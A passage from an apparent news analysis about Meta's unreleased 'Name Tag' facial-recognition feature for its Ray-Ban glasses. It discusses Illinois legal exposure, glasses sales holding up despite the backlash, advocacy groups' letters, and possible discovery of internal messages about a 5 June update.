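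Legal risk is more likely to explain why Meta has not launched the feature at all. A public release could expose it to billions of dollars in claims in Illinois alone, a far more concrete threat than bad publicity. Meta does not seem to have lost many customers so far, as Techsponential reports that sales of the Ray-Ban glasses have risen despite the backlash. The letters may matter more here than they did in June, because the groups that signed them also lobby for privacy laws and ask regulators to investigate, as EPIC did in February.

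If the Illinois lawsuit over Name Tag gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, they could ask for the messages about the 5 June update. Those would show who ordered the removal and when, and whether anyone mentioned the letters.
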